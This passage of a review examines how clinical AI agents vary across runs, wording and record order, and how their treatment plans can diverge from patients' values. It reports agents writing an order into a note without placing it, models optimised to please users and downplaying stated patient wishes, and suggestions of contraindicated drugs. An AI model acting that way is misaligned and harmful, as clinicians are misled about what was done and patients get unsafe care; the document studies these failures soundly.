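The researchers say their study shows that the problem exists, but that the rates they found don't generalise. Both models are far smaller than the ones behind MIRA or AMIE. The researchers also ran them with each parameter compressed to four bits (16 is common), which can make a model less accurate. When they repeated the 0.7 test with an eight-bit version of Qwen, orders still varied in all ten tasks where they had varied before, but in different ways. The misdirected orders disappeared, while the number of tasks with dropped orders rose from four to ten and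 the number with changed clinical content rose from zero to three.

The agents also had to write each server request themselves, including its address. A newer version of MedAgentBench's software has removed that step. MedAgentBench never carried out any orders, so the study can show what the agents sent but not what would have happened to a patient.

The study's most important limit is that it found no task in which all five runs passed with clinically different orders. In two tasks, all five runs passed with orders that differed, but only in their labels. The evidence therefore shows only that weak agents fail in different ways from run to run. These tasks could hardly show more, since most have one right order and an agent that always places it has little room to vary. Real treatment decisions often have several acceptable answers, so an agent could succeed every time and still order different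 drugs.

### A better agent on the same tasks

*MedAgentBench v2*, a paper by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues for the 2026 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing, tested a redesigned agent on all 300 original tasks. The team gave GPT-4.1 separate tools for searching the record, ordering a drug and requesting a test, so it no longer had to construct web requests. They also added a calculator and told the model to write a plan before acting. The agent succeeded on 91% of the tasks, compared with 69.67% for the best model in the original study. It scored 88.67% on 300 new tasks that the team developed with a physician.

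The new tools should prevent most misdirected orders, because the software supplies the address. They can't stop the agent from omitting an order or choosing the wrong dose. The team reported success on a single attempt and did not compare orders across repeated runs.

The 91% success rate puts a rough upper limit on how much the orders could vary. If an agent succeeds on 91% of runs overall, two runs of the same task will both succeed at least 83% (0.91²) of the time, however the failures are spread across tasks. If each task has only one right order, the orders could differ in at most 17% of pairs, compared with 78% for Llama. The limit may be higher for tasks that need an order, because the 91% also includes tasks in which the agent only looks something up.

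Some of the remaining inconsistency came from a gap in the instructions. The HbA1c task's instructions cover patients whose last result is more than a year old but not patients who have never had the test. Chen and colleagues found that the agent ordered a test for some of these untested patients and not for others. They then had a model turn failed tasks into short notes for the agent's prompt, including an instruction to treat a missing result like an old one. With these notes, the success rate rose to 98%.

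The same pattern appears outside medicine. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times each on 19 office tasks such as searching email and scheduling meetings. On a scale where 1 means identical across runs, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the details filled in for each call scored 0.69. The details scored 0.52 when the request was vague and 0.72 when it was clear. Differences in the details rarely affected success in these tasks, since a search for "Alice" works as well as one for "alice". They would matter more in a drug order, where the details include the dose.

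### PhysicianBench carries out the orders

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer and more realistic work. Its 100 tasks are built from real cases at Stanford in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The agent has to read the patient's record, decide what to do, place the orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Here the server actually creates each order, and a program checks that the order exists with the right drug, dose and frequency.

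The researchers tested twelve models, three times each. These are the results for five of them.

| Model | Average success on one run | Tasks that succeeded on all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |

The success rates are low partly because the agent must pass every checkpoint in a task, and tasks average about seven checkpoints. If failures were independent, an agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time would complete only about 46% of the tasks.

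GPT-5.5's errors seem to be partly random and partly systematic. It succeeded on 46.3% of single runs, and on all three runs for 28% of the tasks. With the same single-run rate, an agent would succeed three times in a row on only about 10% of the tasks if its errors were purely random, and on 46.3% if it always got the same result on a given task. The actual 28% is about halfway between. The 300 runs included about 139 successes, and 84 of them came from the 28 tasks where the agent succeeded every time. The other 55 came from tasks with one or two successes each, so the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others for at least 28 of the 100 tasks.

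Liu and colleagues compared the three runs only on success. Two failed runs might have included the same wrong order or two different ones, and readers can't tell which from the published figures. The software logs every tool call, so anyone with the logs could compare the orders without running the agents again.

The study shows that strong models drop orders too. For both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most common failure at the ordering step was writing the correct action in the note but never creating the order. A doctor who read only the note would reasonably assume that the test or drug had been ordered. Ordering problems made up 14% to 21% of each model's missed checkpoints, and the share was similar for strong and weak models. The study didn't report how often an order was missing on one run and present on another, so some of these omissions may happen on every run.

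Two other tests of health care agents also measure how often agents succeed repeatedly, without comparing the orders they place. *FHIR-AgentEval*, a 2026 test set by Mokssit and colleagues, has 43 tasks on appointments and genetic testing. It carries out the agent's requests on a resettable server, then checks both the agent's reply and the resulting record. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, its developers ran each task three times but never compared the contents of the orders. *CHI-Bench* (2026) covers administrative work, such as getting an insurer's approval for treatment. The best of its 30 agent set-ups completed 28.0% of tasks on a single attempt, and none succeeded three times in a row on more than 20% of tasks.

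### Sixty runs in a simulated emergency room

Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) used a stronger model and came closer to comparing orders in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*. They connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a training simulation in which a virtual patient gets better or worse in real time. The agent chose from the same menus of questions, tests and treatments that medical students use, and handled each of four cases 60 times.

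For the three emergency cases, the researchers compared the actions the agent took in each pair of runs. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of actions in both runs by the number in either. It averaged 0.69 for pneumonia, 0.74 for stroke and 0.76 for heart failure. If two pneumonia runs each used 20 distinct actions, an index of 0.69 would mean they shared about 16 and each had about 4 of its own.

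The order of events varied more. Only 3% to 8% of runs began with the most common sequence of ten actions. Taking a temperature before a pulse matters little, but delaying oxygen could harm a patient who is short of it.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Llama's 78%, because the index gives a question to the patient the same weight as an antibiotic, and the paper has no separate figure for drugs or tests. The runs also weren't exact repeats, because small differences in timing changed the screenshots the agent received, and the patient's condition kept changing while the model was working. Despite the variation, the agent completed 95.0% of its emergency runs, compared with 89.3% for students. To complete the pneumonia case, it had to give antibiotics, oxygen, fluids and a drug for fever, so most of the variation there must have been in other actions, in the timing of treatments,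 or in the choice among similar ones.

The agent's diagnosis in that case was much less stable than its treatment, so judging it by diagnosis alone would greatly overstate how erratically it treated the patient. It completed 88.3% of the pneumonia runs but gave pneumonia as the final diagnosis in only 55%, often choosing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs. It reasoned that the patient had sepsis caused by pneumonia, which is medically plausible, but the simulation accepted only one answer. Its final probabilities averaged 47% for pneumonia and 45% for sepsis, so this was another close decision.

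### Newer models repeat their successes more often

The most recent models have been better at repeating a success, at least in office work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of single runs, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on a task averaged only 12%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58% and 47%, so it could usually repeat its successes. Progress was uneven, though, as Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row averaged 18%.

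If that improvement carries over to hospitals, a current agent should drop or change far fewer orders than Llama-3.1-8B did. But GPT-6 Astra still failed on 42% of single runs, and the benchmark doesn't report whether it took the same wrong action each time it failed. One failed run might leave out a blood thinner and the next might order it twice, and these errors would need different safeguards.

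## How far do irrelevant details change the recommendation?

Most of the experiments so far gave a model the same text each time, but in a clinic the text varies. Two people with the same illness describe it differently, and one person may describe it differently to a nurse and a doctor. Speech recognition gets words wrong, and a record copied from another hospital can arrive with its notes in a different order. None of this changes the patient's illness, so it shouldn't change the care. Yet in an Oxford trial, two people who described the same emergency in similar words got opposite replies from a chatbot.

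### Telling a harmless rewording from a changed fact

Suppose a patient says, "For three months I've had a tight pain in my chest when I climb stairs. It goes when I rest. I don't get it in my arm." The agent might receive any of several versions of this statement.

| What the agent receives | Same facts? |
|---|---|
| "My chest's been going tight on the stairs, three months now. I sit down and it's fine. Nothing in the arm." | Yes |
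| The original words, all in capitals | Yes |
| "For three months I've had a really terrible tight pain in my chest..." | Doubtful, because the pain now sounds more severe |
| "...It goes on when I rest..." | No, because chest pain that continues at rest can signal a heart attack |
| "For three months I've had a tight pain in my chest." | No, because the trigger, the relief and the answer about the arm are missing |

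The fourth version adds only one word, but an agent that responds by sending the patient to an emergency department is right to do so, given the information it received. Adding "I'm sure it's only heartburn" would instead test whether a stated opinion changes the model's recommendation.

A practical check is to list the clinical facts and look for each one in both versions. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) used five kinds of fact, namely when the problem started, what sets it off, the main symptom, any accompanying symptoms, and important negatives such as the painless arm. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) used software that tests whether one sentence implies another, and required each version to imply the other. This test has to run both ways to catch the last row of the table, where the original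 implies that the patient has a tight chest pain, but the short version doesn't imply that rest relieves it. Embedding similarity is a poor substitute here too because it can miss a change from "has" to "denies".

A study that doesn't check whether its rewordings change the facts can badly overstate instability. For example, 10 of 100 rewordings might accidentally change the facts. If a model changes its advice for 8 of those 10, as it should, and for 4 of the other 90, the study would report a 12% failure rate when the true rate is about 4%.

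### Gender, tone and formatting

In *The Medium is the Message*, an MIT study from June 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues took 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and altered each in nine ways. They gave every version to GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. From the replies they extracted three decisions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource.

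The team measured how often the advice changed between runs on the unaltered text and subtracted that rate from the rate for the altered text. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Change to the message | Self-care | Visit | Tests and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Gender markers removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
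| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Dramatic wording had the largest effect on all three decisions, but it is also the change least certain to be clinically irrelevant. The instructions for producing it were to use words such as "really" and "very", which can make a symptom sound worse, as in the third row of the chest-pain table. The hesitant versions have a similar problem, since "I think I've developed a rash" expresses some doubt about the rash. Gender can also be relevant, even though the team removed patients with sex-specific conditions, because a possible pregnancy can affect which drugs and scans are safe.

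The formatting rows are better evidence because formatting doesn't change the clinical facts. Capital letters changed the self-care advice in an extra 5.4% of cases. Advice on visits and tests changed less, and the effect of extra spaces on test advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

Many of the changed recommendations were for less care. Across the nine alterations, the share of patients wrongly advised to manage at home, judged against clinicians' answers, rose by about 4 percentage points on average. With extra spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. The researchers set out to show that the advice changes, and they caution that a given alteration won't reliably shift it in one direction.

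In a second experiment, the team scored the model's diagnoses on about 1,300 exam-style cases. Accuracy fell by roughly 7 percentage points on average, whether the model read a written case, asked one question, held a longer conversation or read a summary of that conversation. An appendix reports that 24% of recommendations changed at a temperature of 0, which doesn't isolate the effect of wording because its table lists the same figure for the unaltered messages.

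### Do doctors react to the same details?

The models' behaviour would look less strange if doctors also changed their advice when a patient sounded more dramatic. Two follow-up studies from the same group included human participants.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Changes in the patient's gender or the writing style affected the models' recommendations more than the students', but changes in format affected the students' more. When an AI system had turned a case into a conversation or a summary, the students recommended more self-care and fewer tests. The format may therefore also influence a person who checks an agent's work by reading its summary.

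The second study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used ten qualified physicians and five newer models. It took the physicians' majority view of each original case as the right answer. GPT-4o gave that answer 91.7% of the time and individual physicians gave it 90.5% of the time, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the patient's message was more dramatic.

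Some rewrites might have changed the facts, so the team repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. On these, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B still lost about 3.5 points on average across the gender and tone changes, while Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. MedGemma-27B, the least accurate of the five on the original cases, lost only 1.3.

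Physicians' accuracy on those cases rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison favors them because the team had selected cases where the physicians' majority answer didn't change. The models' losses are harder to dismiss, because most physicians would probably also have changed their advice if a rewrite had made a patient sound seriously ill. They might not have reacted to a subtler change, though, since they were answering only yes-or-no questions.

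### Small models and reworded questions

Alkaeed and colleagues put the most effort into checking that their rewordings kept the original meaning. They started with 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had GPT-4o-mini reword each in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, replacing medical terms with everyday ones, or asking the question differently. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed the two-way implication test. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed those, and 1,761 remained.

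The team tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and always took the most probable answer option, so sampling couldn't change the answer. Depending on the model and question set, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

On one question set, LLaMA3.1-8B changed its answer for about 7% of rewordings, and its correctness changed on 20% of questions. Each question had nearly nine rewordings, so evenly spread changes would have affected almost half of the questions at least once. The changes therefore seem to cluster in certain questions, much as repeated runs disagree more often on close decisions.

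Models changed their answers most when the question was asked differently or put in everyday language, while abbreviations had little effect. The effect of everyday language matters for an agent that interviews patients, because they rarely use medical terms. Medical training didn't reliably make models more consistent. Compression to four bits made some models less consistent, so a clinic that compresses a model to fit its computers may get less stable advice. At full precision, LLaMA3.1-8B changed its answer for only 3% of rewordings on one question set.

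The instructions around a question, which come from the developer or hospital rather than the patient, also matter. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, put 600 questions to five small models in five styles: original, formal, simplified, bare, and roleplay, which told the model to answer as a physician. All 15,000 calls used a temperature of 0.

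Phi-3 Mini gave the same answer in all five styles on only 19.5% of the licensing exam questions. Gemma 2 did so on 127 of the 200 questions (63.5%), but 77 of those answers were wrong. A user who checked Gemma 2's answer by rephrasing the question, and got the same answer each time, would more often than not have received a wrong answer.

Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on these questions was 48.0% with the bare question and 26.5% with the roleplay prompt. Hariprasad concludes that roleplay lowers accuracy across all the models, but Llama 3.2 got its best score on biomedical research questions, 65.0%, with the roleplay prompt. The study cut off each reply after ten tokens and counted replies without a valid option as failures, so a model that began in the role of a doctor may have been cut off before it answered.

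### The same record in a different order

The order in which a model receives the facts can also change the outcome. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built 1,050 cases from published reports and revealed each case one fact at a time. After every fact, the model could wait for more or commit to one of ten diagnoses. The researchers then shuffled only the facts that came before the evidence was sufficient. This changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on which of nine open models they used.

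Those rates include cases where the model gave a diagnosis with one order and none with the other. They also depend on the model being allowed to stop early. If it commits to a diagnosis after five facts, changing the order changes which five it has seen, so its new diagnosis may reflect missing evidence more than confusion about order. But outcomes also differed in many cases where the model waited for sufficient evidence both times, even though it gave the ten diagnoses similar probabilities at that point. Order can also carry clinical meaning. A rash that follows a new drug suggests something different from one that came before it, so a fair test would keep the dates when shuffling the facts.

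An agent that receives the whole record at once can't stop early in this way, but it may still overlook a fact because of where it appears. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), six model variants answered questions about long patient records. They were most accurate (59.5%) when the answer was 20% to 30% of the way through the record, and least accurate (37.6%) when it was 70% to 80% of the way through. The average penalty across the middle of the record was only 2 points, so moving most facts would make little difference. The penalty was largest for laboratory values and drugs, which treatment plans depend on.

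### Errors in transcripts and AI-written notes

A transcription error can change the advice by giving the model a false fact, even if the model reasons correctly from it and the patient hasn't changed. Making the model more consistent wouldn't help.

In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians to compare 298 passages of patients' speech with transcription software's version. The passages came from phone calls after cataract surgery and from mock primary care consultations. In most of them, the transcription errors made no difference to the clinicians' understanding. The share of words that are wrong, which is the usual measure of quality, was a poor guide to which errors mattered. For example, transcribing "there is some extra bleeding" as "there isn't some extra bleeding" reverses the meaning but gets only one word wrong.

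Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and have a language model write the note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes how errors compound between these steps, and cites evidence that they affect people with speech disorders or non-native accents more. Two patients with the same illness could then get different advice because the software transcribed one of them more accurately. A scribe can also attribute words to the wrong person, a problem that accounted for 9.5% of the safety-related feedback from clinicians in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025).

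Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribe products and got 565 notes. AI reviewers tried to refute every suspected error, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one that they could not refute. Many of these errors concerned allergies or drugs, and two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the reviewer's standard, so a hospital can't compare two products' error rates unless the same reviewers checked both.

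There is less evidence about how such errors affect a later diagnosis. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) ran the closest test in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They had a model add one unsupported possibility, such as a disease still to be ruled out, to an existing note in the records of 300 hospital patients. A second model then read the whole record and summarised the hospital stay.

The added disease reappeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was unlikely to accompany it. The rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries nearly always kept the disease as a possibility instead of stating it as fact, and standard quality scores didn't reflect the problem.

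A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the additions were truly unsupported. Seven of those had carried over, and the clinician expected five of these to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The experiment covered only the summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent would act on such an addition, for instance by ordering a scan.

### Are newer models steadier?

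The best current models appear to be much steadier, at least when they diagnose from a complete record. Xia took 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and, without changing the facts, rewrote the complaint and recent history in six styles: neutral, very polite, less educated, anxious, dialect, and medically well informed. Eight models diagnosed every version three times, in Chinese and English, at a temperature of 0. The table gives the Chinese results for the five strongest models.

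| Model | Accuracy across the six styles | Same leading diagnosis on all three identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1% | 95.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen4-Max | 93.0–95.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 91.3–94.0% | 79.8% |

No style changed any of these models' accuracy by 3 points or more. In a case-by-case review of Gemini 4 Carbon, the wording of its main diagnosis changed with style in 22 of the 400 cases, and the changes were only in detail. The same model failed to repeat its diagnosis exactly in 8% of cases when nothing had changed. Smaller models were far less repeatable. MedGemma 1.5 4B gave the same leading diagnosis on all three runs only 17.8% of the time, although some of the diagnoses that differed may be different names for the same disease.

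Xia also found that counting expected medical terms can overstate instability. The share of these terms in the replies was 6.85 percentage points lower for the non-standard styles, which suggested that information had been lost. But the models had mostly repeated the patients' own words in place of the medical terms, so the keyword search missed facts that were there. Xia's preferred measure, which compares all the words in two replies, avoids that problem but could miss a changed dose.

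These cases were easier than many real ones. Each had a complete record and a definite diagnosis, and accuracy was near 98%, which left little room for wording to matter. Xia didn't score treatment choices separately, and the older models in the MIT studies were making decisions about care, where the options are often more evenly matched. No study has tested GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same rewordings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

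The models also received all the information at once. Xia contrasts these results with a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in which patients' communication style did change an agent's advice. In a conversation, how the patient speaks can affect what the agent asks next. If the patient with chest pain begins by talking about a relative's heart attack, the agent may ask about family history and never learn that the pain stops with rest. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that recent models can still have trouble when facts arrive gradually, since the nine models they tested included Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6, both from 2026.

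## When is a treatment plan misaligned with the patient?

A treatment plan is misaligned if it doesn't serve the patient's health and wishes, so a reviewer first needs a definition of what would serve them. A plan can be misaligned even if the diagnosis is correct and the agent gives the same plan on every run, however the patient words the complaint.

### The treatment problem

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, defines the patient's problem as a choice of policy:

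$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[U(T, X)]$$

Here $X$ is what is known about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and kidney function, and $T$ is the treatment. The utility $U$ measures how good the outcome is by the patient's own standards. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing $T$ based on $X$. The best policy, $\pi^*$, has the highest expected utility, which is the average utility over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

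Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can let clots form in the heart. In this invented example, a blood thinner cuts the yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2% and raises the yearly risk of a major bleed from 1% to 3%. For every 100 such patients, the drug prevents three strokes a year and causes two bleeds. If a stroke is as bad as $s$ to this patient and a bleed is as bad as $b$, the drug is worth taking only if

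$$3s \ge 2b, \quad\text{or}\quad s \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\,b$$

A stroke therefore has to be at least two-thirds as bad as a bleed. The table shows the expected harm per 100 patients, with one bleed as the unit.

| How bad is a stroke to the patient? | Harm without the drug | Harm with the drug | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad as a bleed | 11 | 7 | Take it |
| Two-thirds as bad | 4.33 | 4.33 | Tie |
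| Half as bad | 3.5 | 4 | Don't take it |

Most people would probably fear the stroke more, but a patient who refuses blood transfusions, or who has already survived a bleed in the brain, might reasonably belong in the bottom row. Two agents with the same record and trial results will disagree about the drug if one sets the weight of a stroke above two-thirds and the other sets it below. At most one of their plans is right for this patient, even though neither agent has made a medical error.

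Medical facts also change the threshold. If kidney disease meant the drug raised the risk of bleeding to 5% instead of 3%, a stroke would have to be at least one and a third times as bad as a bleed for the drug to be worth taking.

Weisenthal considers the full problem essentially intractable in most cases, because utilities differ between patients and nobody can measure them exactly. Doctors approximate the answer with evidence, experience and conversation. The formula is still useful as a target because it shows what is missing from the methods developers use to build these models.

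### Imitating doctors, summarising trials and pleasing users

A language model learns much of its medicine by imitating text. Weisenthal writes imitation as

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the policy of the doctors whose decisions the model copies, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The patient's utility appears nowhere in this formula. If most doctors treat a disease badly, a perfect imitator treats it badly as well.

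A model trained to imitate doctors can recommend the wrong plan for a patient even if every plan it learned from was right. Suppose 100 past patients had identical records, 80 took a blood thinner, and 20 declined it because they feared bleeding more. Each choice suited the patient, but the notes don't record the reason. A model trained on these notes learns to assign an 80% probability to prescribing the drug. If it samples at a temperature of 1, it gives 68% of similar patients the plan that suits them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). With greedy decoding, it prescribes the drug to everyone, which suits 80%.

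The second version is more accurate and perfectly repeatable, but it is wrong on every run for the minority of patients who fear bleeding more. The first version was right for them a fifth of the time. Making the agent repeatable turned random errors into systematic ones that all affect this minority.

A trial usually estimates a treatment's average effect on one outcome, such as the number of strokes, so a summary of trials leaves out outcomes they didn't measure and can hide large differences between patients. A drug that prevents three strokes per 100 people might prevent six per 100 in one half of them and none in the other. Guidelines turn these averages into cut-offs, which help a doctor who sees many patients but don't account for how bad a particular patient would consider a bleed.

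Chatbots also learn to produce answers that users like. In Weisenthal's notation, the developer maximises $S(A, Q)$, the user's satisfaction with answer $A$ to question $Q$. The user may not be the patient, and a patient may be happier with a reassuring answer than with an accurate one. Developers can test different replies on millions of users and keep the ones that work, but they can't ethically experiment on patients' treatment in the same way. Weisenthal's account is simplified, since developers also reward correct answers to questions that have them, such as exam questions, but those rewards don't measure how patients fare.

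Kaul and Khurshid (2026) centre their argument in *Position* on that last point. They reviewed the training data of medical models published since 2023 and found that the large language models learned from publications, guidelines, exam questions and sometimes patient records, but not from treatments paired with their later outcomes. Only some much smaller models, trained on coded hospital records instead of prose, had that information. Doctors in training, however, spend years watching what happens to patients after treatment.

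A model trained on text may still plan well, because guidelines and trial reports condense a great deal of evidence about outcomes. Weisenthal also accepts that a chatbot may do as well as doctors who rely on rules of thumb. The weakness of training on text should matter most where these sources offer little guidance, as with patients who have unusual combinations of illnesses or unusual priorities.

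### Whose values do the models express?

When a plan depends on priorities that the patient hasn't stated, the agent has to assume what they are. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin et al., 2026) estimated the priorities of 12 models from their choices in 50 cases. Each case offered two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or letting them leave. The researchers labelled each option by whether it promoted, violated or didn't affect four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good fairly).

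Each model answered every case ten times at a temperature of 1, and 25 US physicians answered once. The typical model gave the same recommendation on at least nine of its ten runs in 82% of the cases. The physicians were far more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option received more than 70% of their votes. How much a model's answers to a case varied was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were (the average correlation was −0.005).

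That seems to conflict with the ward study, in which models often changed their advice on close decisions. Perhaps the ward decisions were close because the medical evidence was balanced, while these were close because people rank values differently. A model may have learned a firm ranking of its own. If so, a consistent answer to such a question reflects the model's priorities and is weak evidence of the patient's.

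To estimate the priorities, Chandak and colleagues fitted a weight $w_v$ for each value $v$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v$$

Here $p$ is how often the model chose the first option, and $\Delta_v$ is the difference between the two options' labels for that value. They then converted the weights into percentage shares. Autonomy had a share of 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The cases state what the patient or family wants, so the low shares suggest that these models were more likely to recommend something else. The other eight models were within the distance from the group's profile that included 95% of individual physicians.

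The exact percentages depend on who labels the cases. When other physicians relabelled them, any two agreed on only 59% of labels on average, and the new labels changed the top value for 6 of the 12 models. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians, so that finding is more reliable. The comparison also doesn't suit Weisenthal's purpose, because it uses the average doctor's utility instead of the patient's.

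These priorities would be hard to spot in a single reply. In their explanations, the models mentioned most of the values on both sides of each dilemma, but they usually reached the same recommendation as before. When the researchers reversed the value-laden details of a case, three models changed their recommendation 23% of the time, compared with 3% when the case was unchanged.

Another experiment shows why repeatable answers don't establish that a model is aligned with the patient. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 short yes-or-no dilemmas, three times each, at a temperature of 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B never changed an answer between runs, though Claude refused one case every time. Yet Claude endorsed the proposed action in 42.4% of its answers and Llama in 16.7%. When the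 two disagree on a question that the patient's wishes decide, at least one of them is wrong, but the study had no answer key, so it can't show which.

### Wishes that the agent mentions but barely uses

A patient can avoid the model's default priorities by stating a wish, but only if the model changes the plan in response. Basu (2026) tested this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* with two vignettes, one about cancer and one about heart disease. Each version of a vignette ended with a different patient preference, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, or with no stated preference. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each recommended a plan and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

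All four models acknowledged the patient's values in every reply, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1, with the other two in between. When a patient's wish implied that a rating should move in a particular direction, DeepSeek-R1's rating always moved in that direction, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

This is weak evidence that models ignore patients' wishes, because Basu ran each version only once and the models graded their own plans. A small shift can also be correct if the usual plan already suits a cautious patient. Gemini 3 Pro's plans averaged 2 on the scale when the patient stated no preference, so a request for gentler care could lower the rating by only about one point.

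The models' defaults differed more clearly. Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its plans 3.5 on average, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's were also at 2. A patient who states no preference may therefore get more aggressive care from one hospital's agent than from another's. To check whether a plan reflects a patient's wish, a tester can remove the wish, run the case again and see whether the plan changes as it should. The experiment suggests that this is a better check than looking for a sentence about the wish.

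### Missed contraindications

A contraindication is a condition that makes a treatment dangerous for a particular patient. Missing one is an error about probabilities, not values, because the agent underestimates how likely the treatment is to do harm. *ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations* reports that ChatGPT suggested the blood thinner dabigatran for patients with atrial fibrillation and end-stage kidney disease. The kidneys clear most of that drug, so it can build up in these patients and cause bleeding. ChatGPT also suggested carvedilol for a patient with asthma and a previous heart attack. Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug often used after heart attacks, but it can tighten the airways in people with asthma.

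Both suggestions fit the heart condition and are wrong because of the second illness. Training text may encourage this kind of error. *LABEL* (2026) examines whether medical writing records what a drug treats more thoroughly than who should avoid it. It compares the two kinds of fact within each of 574 drugs, so that how well known a drug is couldn't distort the result. It recommends that clinical systems look up safety information in structured databases and regulatory documents instead of relying on what a model learned in training.

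Early models often made such errors. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians reviewed drug plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 had written for eight intensive care cases. Depending on the model, 16.3% to 57.1% of the plans contained a life-threatening recommendation. Those figures are now of historical interest. The small safety review of MIRA's orders found no severe drug interactions.

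### Outdated and foreign guidelines

An agent may also follow a guideline that no longer applies, or one that doctors use in another country. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an outdated rule for staging a tumour (classifying how far it has spread) can lead to the wrong cancer treatment even if the model follows every later step correctly. The mistake is harder to notice if the explanation cites real evidence that was valid under the earlier standard.

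Treatment guidelines can also differ between countries that have the same research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator with about ten variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use one with about 50 variables besides bone density, age and gender. A patient near the treatment threshold could qualify for a drug under one system but not the other.

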